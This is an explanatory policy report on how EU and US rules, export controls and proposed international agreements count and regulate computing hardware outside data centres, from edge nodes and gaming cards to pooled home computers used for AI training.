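The count treats each node as one, whether it is a single server or a whole edge data centre. In-country data centres are 6% of the nodes, but according to the Commission they could account for up to 92% of the electrical power if all nodes ran at their maximum rating. On-premise nodes make up 89% of the count, but they and the near and far edge nodes would together account for the remaining 8% of the power.

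The Commission does not give the power of an on-premise node, but a rough calculation is possible. Assume that each half-rack draws 5 kilowatts:

6,600 nodes × 5 kW = 33,000 kW = 33 MW

If 33 megawatts is at most 8% of the total, the EU's qualifying edge nodes have at least about 410 megawatts combined. The data centres among them would then average at least 0.85 megawatts, or 170 times as much as an on-premise node. A country that gained 100 on-premise nodes and lost one edge data centre could therefore report strong growth in its number of edge nodes even though its edge capacity had fallen.

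Power is a better unit than the number of nodes, but it does not measure AI compute. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so a 5-kilowatt half-rack could run about four of these chips. If every on-premise node in the EU were full of them, the total would be about 26,000 H100-equivalents, under 2% of the AI computing power that China reported for the end of 2025. The real figure is probably much lower, because many of these nodes presumably hold ordinary servers that collect sensor data or control machines.

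### The 12 gigawatts in data centres

The Commission's separate estimate for data centres is about 12 gigawatts in 2025. The assumed 33 megawatts of on-premise nodes would be about 0.3% of that, and all 17,000 on-premise nodes, including those that fail the tests, would be only 0.7%. The 12-gigawatt figure could be off by several times that amount from rounding alone.

Technopolis and its partners produced this estimate too, for a study on cloud computing and AI. They combined the commercial sites in Data Center Map, others they found through a survey, and the publicly known sites of the largest cloud companies. They left out data centres that companies and public administrations run for their own use.

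Adding the edge nodes to the 12 gigawatts would count some sites twice, because public edge sites in the directory can appear in both European counts. Both counts may also miss a bank's own data centre or a university's server room. These are excluded from the 12 gigawatts because they are private, and they are edge nodes only if they belong to an edge infrastructure. This missing group could be far larger than the on-premise nodes, since it includes entire corporate data centres, but its size cannot be estimated from the EU figures.

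The gap may distort comparisons between countries. The Commission ranks member states by data-centre capacity per person, with Hungary at the bottom, and cautions that the figures are less useful as a full inventory where companies and public bodies host more of their own computing. The comparison also includes capacity planned for the near future. Its EU average, which excludes Ireland as an outlier, is 2.43 megawatts per 100,000 people, or about 10.8 gigawatts across the other 26 countries. This is close to the headline figure of 12 gigawatts, which suggests that the headline figure may also include some planned sites.

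### What the proposed law would measure

The European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* in June 2026. The Commission points out in the explanatory memorandum that the Digital Decade has a target for edge nodes but none for compute capacity or data centres. Article 15 would require the Commission to directly track the EU's available compute capacity, "including edge computing capacity", along with the demand for data-centre capacity and the gap between the two.

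Article 15 sets no unit or method for measuring or comparing supply and demand. It describes supply as compute and demand as data centres, so the Commission would have to convert one into the other before subtracting. Megawatts would be the easy choice, since both the 12-gigawatt estimate and the data-centre industry already use them, but a megawatt of old office servers would then count the same as a megawatt of new AI chips. The article also doesn't specify whether "available" means installed anywhere in the EU or open to outside customers, which would determine whether on-premise nodes belong in the total.

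The choice could affect which areas the Commission identifies as underserved. Member states could use those areas for "acceleration zones", where data-centre developers get faster permits. A project that relieves a major shortage in such an area would also meet one of the criteria for "strategic project" status, which requires at least two. If the Commission kept leaving out companies' own sites, a region whose factories and hospitals have plenty of private servers could appear to have less computing power than it does, although a firm that needs to rent computing power would still face a shortage there.

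The proposal would also set up a "EuroCloud Federation", through which public bodies could share spare cloud and data-centre capacity with one another at cost. This could reveal some of the uncounted hardware, because a ministry or university would have to know what capacity it has before offering any. Only public entities could take part, and hardware that private companies own would not qualify.

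The edge-node target may also change. The 2022 decision required the European Commission to review all the Digital Decade targets by 30 June 2026 and to propose changes if technical or economic developments made them necessary. In mid-June, the Commission still described that review as upcoming.

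## How do laws with compute thresholds treat hardware outside data centres?

The EU has only proposed to measure its compute capacity, but several laws already impose duties based on amounts of computing power. Whether they cover hardware outside data centres depends on what they measure. Laws that count the operations used to train a model apply wherever the training happens, so a gaming card at home counts the same as a data-centre chip. A US reporting rule from 2023, since revoked, applied only to very large groups of machines in a single data centre. US export controls are based on a chip's speed and intended market, and they do not restrict most gaming cards.

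### Training thresholds count operations anywhere

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company that offers the model must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Unless it can show that the model is an exception, it must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents.

The EU AI Act sets no condition on where training takes place. It applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere. The Act counts training compute cumulatively, and one of its recitals includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that an AI model produces).

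The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models offer two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × average utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually reaches. The other method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training examples

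The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, derives the factor of six in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). For each training example, a model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce its output. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes another four operations per parameter, making six in total.

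Neither formula has a term for location, ownership or the network between the chips. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens (pieces of text) takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, whether on one supercomputer or on thousands of home computers. The second formula is much easier to use for a pooled network, because the first requires a record of every contributor's card and how heavily it was used.

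Splitting a training run among many owners therefore doesn't lower the total, but it makes it harder to tell who is responsible. According to the guidelines, when a consortium has a model developed and puts it on the market, the coordinator is usually the provider, though the consortium itself may be. By that reasoning, a start-up that runs a pooled network, rather than a person who lends it one card, would be responsible for all the computation its contributors supply. It is unclear who would have to notify the Commission if a network had no coordinator.

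The guidelines have a separate rule for companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify someone else's model. Such a company generally becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A machine in a server room with eight H100s at 40% utilisation does about 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. It would take about 99 years to reach a third of the compute used to train a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model, but only four months for a 10^23 FLOP model, which is roughly where the guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose.

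California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including later fine-tuning and other material changes by the developer. It also sets no condition on where training takes place. A frontier developer is a person who trains such a model, or starts to, and who uses or intends to use that much computing power. The coordinator of a pool probably "uses" its contributors' cards in this sense, but this is an interpretation, since the law does not mention pooled hardware. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so few volunteer networks would ever have to meet them.

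New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, has the same 10^26 threshold and revenue test as California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 also required the training to have cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing, but the amendment removed this test. It would have priced computing on donated home computers as if it had been rented from a cloud provider.

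The BIS framework, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, used the same 10^26 figure for controls on exporting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It was the most explicit of these texts about hardware, counting all training operations "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations that produced the data. If that model's weights were unpublished too, the operations that trained it also counted, though no operation counted twice.

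Under the Diffusion Rule, location still affected whether training needed permission, but not how compute was counted. The rule's text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), barred approved data-centre operators from training such a model "in whole or in part" outside the United States and 18 allies without authorisation. Models with published weights were exempt. A pool that published its finished model's weights would therefore have been exempt from the export control, whereas the EU Act still applies risk-related duties to open models above 10^25 FLOP. BIS does not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements.

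### A reporting rule for single data centres

A training threshold applies to a model, so a government may learn of a large run only when the developer reports it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also required reports on computing clusters. It covered any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, provided the machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". "Transitively" means that two machines count as connected even if the link between them runs through others.

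The order required companies, individuals and other organisations that acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster to report its location and total computing power. Private owners were therefore not exempt, but hardware could be exempt because of how it was arranged.

It takes about 100,000 H100s to reach 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit format. But the order didn't specify a number format, and at the H100's 8-bit speed about 50,500 chips would have been enough. In September 2024, BIS proposed more detailed rules that would have excluded sparsity from the calculation and raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. It never finalised them, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

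No server room or edge node would have been nearly this large. Even if all of the EU's qualifying on-premise edge nodes had been filled with H100s and put in one building, they would have reached only about a quarter of the required speed. The co-location condition mattered more for data centres. A company with 60,000 H100s at each of two sites would have had 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in total in 16-bit format, but neither site would have been a reportable cluster. The company could still have trained one model across both sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

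### One million gaming cards

The gap between the two kinds of threshold is widest for home computers. Suppose that a million people each lend a gaming card that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit format, about half the speed of an RTX 5090:

1,000,000 cards × 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^20 FLOP/s

A pool of graphics cards spread across a million homes can have the same theoretical peak speed as a cluster that Executive Order 14110 covered. But the order covered only clusters housed in a single data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. Nobody would have had to report the pool, because the cards are not in one place and a home internet connection of 100 megabits per second is a thousand times slower than the order's threshold.

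Now suppose that the pool trains one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 30% utilisation. This utilisation is hypothetical, and what internet-connected cards really achieve in training is a separate matter. The hardware formula from the EU guidelines gives:

10^20 FLOP/s × 8,640,000 s × 0.30 ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP

| Rule | Threshold | One million home cards | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
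| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^20 operations per second in one data centre | 10^20 FLOP/s in a million homes | No |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes, after about 4 days |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes, after about 39 days, though the main duties also depend on revenue |

The result for the EU depends little on the assumed utilisation. Over 100 days, the pool would pass the EU threshold at any utilisation above 1.2%, but it would need 11.6% to pass 10^26. If the cards computed at full speed but only 6.25% of the time, like the machines that exchange results at every step in the example from Kryś and colleagues, the pool would do about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and below the American ones.

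### How export controls tell a gaming card from a data-centre chip

US export controls apply to chips one at a time, before anyone has connected them to anything. Their main measure is total processing performance (TPP). BIS defines it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because each step is two operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest score among them, calculated without sparsity.

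A chip with a TPP of 4,800 can do 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Halving the bit length usually doubles the speed, so the TPP stays about the same. A country that published its computing power in TPP would avoid much of the confusion over number formats in China's totals.

The table applies the formula to NVIDIA's published speeds. The gaming cards reach these 8-bit speeds when they keep running totals in 16 bits.

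| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Share of an H100 by TPP | Share of an H100 in 16-bit format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1 | 1 |
| RTX 5090 | 838 | 6,704 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| RTX 4090 | 661 | 5,285 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| RTX 4090 D | 588 | 4,707 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

TPP, like Epoch AI's 8-bit comparison, makes gaming cards look about twice as strong as the 16-bit measure does, so adding up TPP scores would overstate what a stock of gaming cards could do in training.

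The strictest category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The density test is presumably meant to stop buyers from combining many small, fast chips. The controls also cover any computer that contains a controlled chip.

Many gaming cards would meet these limits, so BIS also considers whether a chip was designed or marketed for data centres. If it was not, and its TPP is below 4,800, these controls do not apply at all, even when the buyer is in China. This excludes nearly all personal devices. For example, a laptop chip that does 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 320.

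The RTX 4090 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 5,285, above the threshold of 4,800, so its export is controlled. Because it is a gaming card, exporters can use two licence exceptions. Advanced Computing Authorized covers most of the world and requires no advance notice. For China, Macau and more than 20 other countries under US arms embargoes, exporters must use Notified Advanced Computing, which requires telling the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at least 25 days before shipping. NVIDIA instead made a slower version for the Chinese market, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP just under 4,800.

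The purpose test depends on how a company designs and sells a chip, not on where the chip ends up, so an H100 in a hospital basement is still a data-centre chip under these rules. NVIDIA's L40S, a data-centre card with a TPP of about 5,900, uses the same silicon design as the RTX 4090 and is close to it in speed, but exporters can use the gaming-card exceptions only for the 4090. The rules still class the 4090 as a gaming card when it is installed in a data centre.

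BIS considers how the chips will be used when an exporter gives notice of a shipment to China. Its reviewers check whether the chips will go into a data-centre cluster or a stand-alone machine such as a workstation, and whether the chip's TPP is above 2,800 or its memory bandwidth above 1,000 gigabytes per second. The exporter must state the total TPP of any cluster the chips will join. For these shipments at least, US officials can get some idea of whether buyers are assembling gaming cards into larger systems.

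### National quotas that ignored gaming cards

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule used TPP, previously a score for chips, to set limits for countries in three tiers. The United States and 18 allies had no national limit. For China and the other embargoed countries, BIS would continue to refuse nearly all licences. Every other country got an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached this total and then refuse them. A government that gave security assurances could have its allocation doubled.

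*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, converts the allocation to 49,901 H100s. The limit was on computing power rather than the number of chips, so the same allocation would have allowed only about 22,000 of NVIDIA's newer B200s.

The rule's method of counting was much narrower than a measure of national compute capacity, although the rule described the allocation as a permitted "cumulative installed base". According to the text in AGORA, BIS would add up the TPP of controlled data-centre-class items "licensed to each destination", starting in 2025. The total excluded chips that a country had imported earlier and chips outside US jurisdiction.

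Gaming cards apparently used no quota either. This is not explicit in the rule, but only licensed items count, and exporters could send an RTX 4090 to these countries under a licence exception. *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington, explains that the rule extended this exception to nearly the whole world. By TPP, about 150,000 RTX 4090s would have equalled a country's entire allocation. By 16-bit performance, they would have equalled about 25,000 H100s, which is half the allocation but still a large amount of uncounted hardware.

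A different exception covered company server rooms. Each buyer outside the embargoed countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which CSIS converts to 1,699 H100s. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) confirms that these orders did not count against the national allocation. The limit applied to each corporate group, but there was no limit on the number of groups. Ten groups that each imported the maximum for three years would together have had about 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the whole national allocation, and none would have counted against it.

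Large data centres had separate allowances too. An operator that BIS had approved for one country could install up to 5.06 billion TPP there by 2027, equivalent to about 320,000 H100s and more than six times the national allocation. Companies from the United States and its allies that could build worldwide could place no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one country outside the group of allies. A country could therefore have used up its quota while hosting many times that amount of compute in the largest data centres and in people's homes.

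These exclusions fit the rule's purpose, which was to keep large clusters for training advanced models in a small group of countries. BIS set the low-volume limit well below what it thought such training required. But a researcher who used the quota totals to measure national compute capacity would have missed a lot of hardware at both ends of the range.

### The rules in 2026

The quotas never took full effect. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. It told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

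A year later, BIS was still using part of the Diffusion Rule's text. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, applies the worldwide licence requirement to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another embargoed country, wherever the company's office is. This requirement dates from 2023, but the rule had moved it to the provision that BIS otherwise declines to enforce. The lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) say the guidance came at a time of uncertainty over the rules for these exports.

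Little has changed for gaming cards, because the guidance lets exporters use the existing licence exceptions, including the two for chips not meant for data centres. An exporter can send an RTX 4090 to a gamer in Germany without a licence. If the buyer is the Singapore office of a Chinese company, the exporter has to notify BIS first or apply for a licence.

The bigger change in 2026 concerned data-centre chips for China. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export NVIDIA's H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. To qualify, chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. The H200's TPP is 15,832, the same as the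 H100's. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes denial for shipments to China from other countries, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

This policy also limits quantities, but the limits are of little use for measuring a country's compute. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed 50% of shipments of the same product to US customers, so a company that has shipped 100,000 units of a chip to US customers can send at most 50,000 to China. The limit is calculated separately for each product, so it gives no national total, and it rises with US shipments.

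## Which small and personal hardware would proposed AI agreements leave alone?

Some researchers have proposed international agreements that would go much further than existing laws, but even the strictest detailed draft would not require inspections of people's gaming computers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published this draft in November 2025. The draft would place any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s under international monitoring, a limit that about 40 of the fastest gaming cards would reach. However, a home card could lose its exemption by joining a pooled network, and the limit might have to fall as training methods improve.

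### Why proposals start with large clusters

Much of the reasoning comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), which gives four reasons why governments can control computing hardware more easily than data, algorithms or skilled staff. Large data centres are easy to detect because they can cover several football fields and use a great deal of electricity. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, while anyone can copy a published algorithm. Chips are also easy to count and measure, and only a few companies design and make the most advanced ones.

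A gaming card at home has only some of these properties. Its speed is as easy to measure as an H100's, and both are NVIDIA products. But nobody can see the card from outside the house, and a government could stop its owner from using it only by taking it away. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Inspectors could visit all of those, but not millions of homes.

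They would also learn little from the homes. Sastry and colleagues expected phones and similar devices to do a lot of inference, but not to train or run the most powerful models, so they recommended leaving small-scale AI hardware out of any controls. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* lists this first among Sastry and colleagues' five principles for limiting the risks of compute governance, such as invasion of privacy and concentration of power.

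The argument is now stronger for training models than for running them. According to *AI Goes Off the Grid*, models that run on personal computers are now only a few months behind the best proprietary ones, and regulators cannot see them. Exempting personal devices therefore also exempts a good deal of capable AI.

### The 16-H100 line

The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. To enforce these limits, countries would have to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

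A group of chips is a covered cluster if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in either of two ways:

- **Speed:** more than 15,824 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit format, or a total processing performance (TPP) above 253,184.
- **Memory:** more than 1,280 gigabytes on the AI chips.

Chips count as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between the machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over any network.

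Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 partly because of how long training would take. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the reporting threshold, so owners just below the line could easily exceed it in secret. Reaching 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins, would take about two years. Scher and colleagues also considered enforcement, and think that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find but that those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

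The limit of 16 H100s would affect server rooms much more than homes. A university department could keep two standard servers with eight H100s each, but a third would put it over the limit. Most of the EU's on-premise edge nodes would be exempt, since each could probably run only about four H100s.

Owners of covered clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move their chips to a monitored facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very burdensome, because cloud customers already use chips remotely. It would be a bigger change for a hospital that bought its own servers to avoid sending patient data elsewhere.

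Under the draft, a "Coalition Technical Body" would coordinate inspections and propose technical rules, including the exact definition of an AI chip and any change to the threshold. Scher and colleagues say the threshold might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. In urgent cases the body's director-general could change it immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the agreement's governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

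### How many gaming cards make 16 H100s?

An RTX 5090, one of the best gaming cards, has about a fifth of an H100's 16-bit speed and two-fifths of its memory. The draft states its speed limit in two forms that are equivalent for an H100 but not for gaming cards, so the number of gaming cards needed for a cluster to be covered depends on which form is used. The table shows how many cards it takes to exceed each limit.

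| Card | 16-bit speed | TPP | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 76 | 38 | 41 |
| RTX 4090 (24 GB) | 96 | 48 | 54 |

Exceeding any one limit is enough to require monitoring, so the memory limit matters even if inspectors measure speed in 16-bit format. Nobody could keep more than 40 RTX 5090s together without monitoring. If inspectors used TPP instead, the maximum would be 37, and lowering the limit to 8 H100-equivalents would reduce that to 18.

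Very few people own this many cards, so Scher and colleagues are probably right that the line would have little effect on hobbyists. However, reaching it costs much less with gaming cards. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, while 38 RTX 5090s at the launch price of $1,999 would cost about $76,000. An animation studio could easily spend that much. A gaming café with 60 RTX 4090s would also be over the line, although nobody there trains AI.

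For ordinary devices, the definition of an AI chip matters more than the number 16. The draft's definition includes neural processing units, which many new laptops and phones contain, and may include other hardware that people can repurpose for AI. In one office building, 792 laptops with a TPP of 320 each would exceed the speed limit. If main memory counted as AI memory, 81 laptops with 16 gigabytes each or three of Apple's M3 Ultra desktops with 512 gigabytes each would exceed the memory limit.

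Scher and colleagues clearly do not want to inspect ordinary offices. A precise definition could exclude these machines, but none exists yet, and the 16-H100 threshold alone would not exclude them.

Sales of new gaming cards depend on the same definition. Under the draft, inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory until someone installs it in a declared facility. If gaming cards counted as AI chips, people probably couldn't buy new ones for use at home. In their notes, Scher and colleagues suggest a narrower approach that would identify current AI chips by features such as specialised matrix circuits and large amounts of high-bandwidth memory. The RTX 5090 has the circuits but uses a different type of memory, so it might be exempt.

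### What happens when home computers work together

Executive Order 14110 would not have covered a million home gaming cards working together, but the MIRI draft probably would. Its definition of a networked cluster includes chips that "are networked to perform workloads together", with no minimum connection speed. Read literally, this covers 38 RTX 5090s in 38 different homes if they share a task.

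The bandwidth test could have the same effect. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. But the draft adds up the connections between machines, so 251 homes with 100 megabits per second each would together exceed the limit.

A pool of home computers could not comply with the rules for covered clusters unless its members moved their cards to a declared facility. The draft applies to hardware that could train or run AI, whatever it is used for, so Folding@home would be a covered cluster even though it simulates proteins. That may be unintended, but the coverage of pools that train AI is more likely deliberate, since the draft also restricts research into decentralised methods that would allow development outside monitored facilities.

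The draft's training limits would also apply to pools. A million cards, each running at 10^14 FLOP/s with 30% utilisation, would reach the monitoring threshold in less than six minutes and the level at which training is banned in about nine hours. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run above the monitoring threshold in person at the training facility, which a pool does not have. In practice, the draft would exempt personal devices used separately but prohibit most large pools of them.

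### Proposals with higher lines

Other proposals would leave far more hardware alone. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, treats Executive Order 14110 as a precedent for reporting rules. The order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second was about 6,300 times the MIRI draft's, so no university server room would have come near it. Ansari concludes that the order showed such reporting is workable, although nobody tested its accuracy against companies that wanted to evade it. That conclusion seems generous, since the US government never finalised the detailed rules.

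The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing global AI governance* proposes an international register of "large-scale computing clusters", whose owners would report each cluster's location and capacity. The register would presumably leave out personal devices and most server rooms, though its scope would depend on what counts as large-scale.

Some proposals would put controls inside the chips. Ansari describes a plan by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which includes chips that stop after a set number of operations. A limit on cluster size would not affect someone with one gaming card, but a limit inside the chip would, unless manufacturers left it out of gaming cards. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough.

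The MIRI draft would start with a higher threshold. Its implementation plan begins with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and contain most of the chips. The table shows how many gaming cards would equal each stage's threshold, measured by total processing performance (TPP).

| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring | Approximate number of RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents | 23,600 |
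| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | 2,360 |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | 236 |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | 38 |

The timetable conflicts with the draft's main text, which gives countries 120 days to move all covered clusters into declared facilities. Two years seems more realistic for the smallest clusters.

### The cost to privacy

Governments would need more intrusive methods to find smaller clusters. Satellite images can reveal a site with 10,000 H100s, but 16 H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. For clusters of this size, the methods Scher and colleagues consider most useful are compulsory reporting, payments to owners who give up their chips or move them, sting operations and monitoring of the black market.

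Some of the proposed measures would affect people far below the threshold. Scher and colleagues want governments to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent. If that limit applied to the total in an order, monitoring could include anyone who bought three RTX 5090s together. The implementation plan would also require location tracking on any chip that receives performance or security updates. If that included gaming cards, someone with a single card would have to choose between being tracked and missing security updates.

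Scher and colleagues oppose extending monitoring to consumer computers. They doubt that governments could do it, and they consider it morally undesirable even if it would work. But keeping the proposed threshold may become harder. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, expects compute governance to become infeasible if a single consumer card can ever train a catastrophically dangerous model.

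About 76 RTX 5090s match the 16-bit speed of 16 H100s. If better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of 3 each year, one card could do the present work of 16 H100s after about four years, or after about one year at a factor of 60. This calculation ignores memory, which would slow a single card down or stop it from training larger models. Even so, it explains why the draft restricts research into better algorithms as well as hardware. Without the research restrictions, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold or accept that it protected them less each year.

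The exemption also assumes that no dangerous model exists yet. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and would fit in the 1,280 gigabytes that the draft allows without monitoring. If such a model were dangerous, governments would have a reason to inspect even small clusters, and Barnett warns that containing it might be prohibitively difficult.

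### Would governing AI compute mean controlling all computers?

Mueller (2024) argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* that AI cannot be separated from computing in general, so governing it would require controls on chips, other devices, networks, data and software. Mueller argues that these controls would seriously harm free expression, competition and innovation. A later paper by Mueller, *It's just distributed computing*, examines five proposals for governing AI and concludes that AI governance would mean "total control of distributed computing".

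The MIRI draft supports part of this argument. It would regulate chips and the connections between them, require developers to submit their training data and code for larger runs, and limit those runs to approved techniques. These measures affect computing power, networks, data and software, the four parts of the system Mueller describes. But they fall far short of total control, because most personal devices would remain unmonitored and small training runs would need no approval. Mueller's description would become more accurate if better algorithms forced governments to lower the threshold for regulation towards the computing power of a single gaming card.

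Mueller would regulate particular uses of AI instead, which would leave hardware of every size alone. Sastry and colleagues had considered this approach and found it insufficient for the most severe risks. People can run copies of a model on relatively little hardware, so a regulator would struggle to find every harmful use. This is a good reason to regulate training as well, but it does not show how low a hardware limit should be.

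Defenders of compute governance reply that advanced AI still needs hardware that few people have. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train frontier models, even across several sites. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases without inspecting anyone's home. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, says the internet is too slow and unreliable for ordinary computers to train a frontier model together. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, could weaken this argument because it requires less communication between chips.

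The reply works for high thresholds but not for the MIRI draft's. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 117 days. At 2025 prices, these chips would cost about $3 million, which thousands of companies and universities could afford. A government can therefore ignore small hardware for now if it only wants to oversee frontier models, but it has to look for much smaller clusters if it wants to stop training at 10^24 FLOP.

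### What decentralised training changes

Kryś and colleagues take a position between Mueller and the defenders. They warn that decentralised training could make large runs harder to detect and stop, since a network with no central organiser has nobody a government could order to shut it down. If many small clusters can train one model together, limiting the size of each cluster may not be enough. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for traffic typical of training, but they would have to monitor home connections too, which would undo much of the privacy benefit of exempting home computers.

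Kryś and colleagues still expect export controls to matter, because decentralised training changes how people can use chips but does not reduce the number they need. This argument is convincing for pools of data-centre chips but weaker for pools of home computers, since US rules let exporters send most gaming cards to most countries without a licence. To control training more precisely, Kryś and colleagues suggest that export rules could put more weight on memory speed and the networking equipment inside servers. Such rules would probably affect gaming cards less than data-centre chips, which have faster memory and links.

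They also see benefits in decentralised training. For example, it could let hospitals or car owners help train a model without handing over their data. This privacy benefit comes from keeping the data where it is, as in federated learning, so pooling many people's computers to train on public web pages would not provide it.

Their other main argument is that models built and owned by many people could reduce the power of a few large companies. Pools could give more people a say in how a model is built, but Kryś and colleagues themselves expect the largest companies to keep their lead, partly because those companies can adopt any better training method the pools invent.

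## How much computing hardware do people and firms own outside data centres?

Gaming cards, laptops, phones and cars, which most laws and proposals do not cover, have a combined nominal capacity of very roughly 15 to 35 million H100-equivalents worldwide. AI chips designed for data centres had about 31 million by the middle of 2026. The figure for devices is much less certain, because it depends on sales data and on assumptions about how fast devices are and how long they last. Data-centre chips are concentrated in the United States, so in many other countries devices probably still have more nominal capacity than data centres.

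### Ways to count devices

The most common method starts from sales and subtracts the devices that have gone out of use:

stock this year = stock last year + devices sold − devices retired

Sales figures for graphics cards are fairly good. Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, reports that manufacturers shipped 11.2 million desktop cards worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. There are almost no figures on retirements, so researchers usually assume a fixed lifetime, as CAICT does when it adds up six years of server shipments. If sales are steady, assuming a lifetime of six years instead of three doubles the estimated stock.

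Lifetime matters much less for data-centre chips, because sales have grown so fast. The totals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database include every chip sold since the data begin, without subtracting retired chips. If the stock triples every year, as it did in 2025, chips more than two years old make up only a ninth of it.

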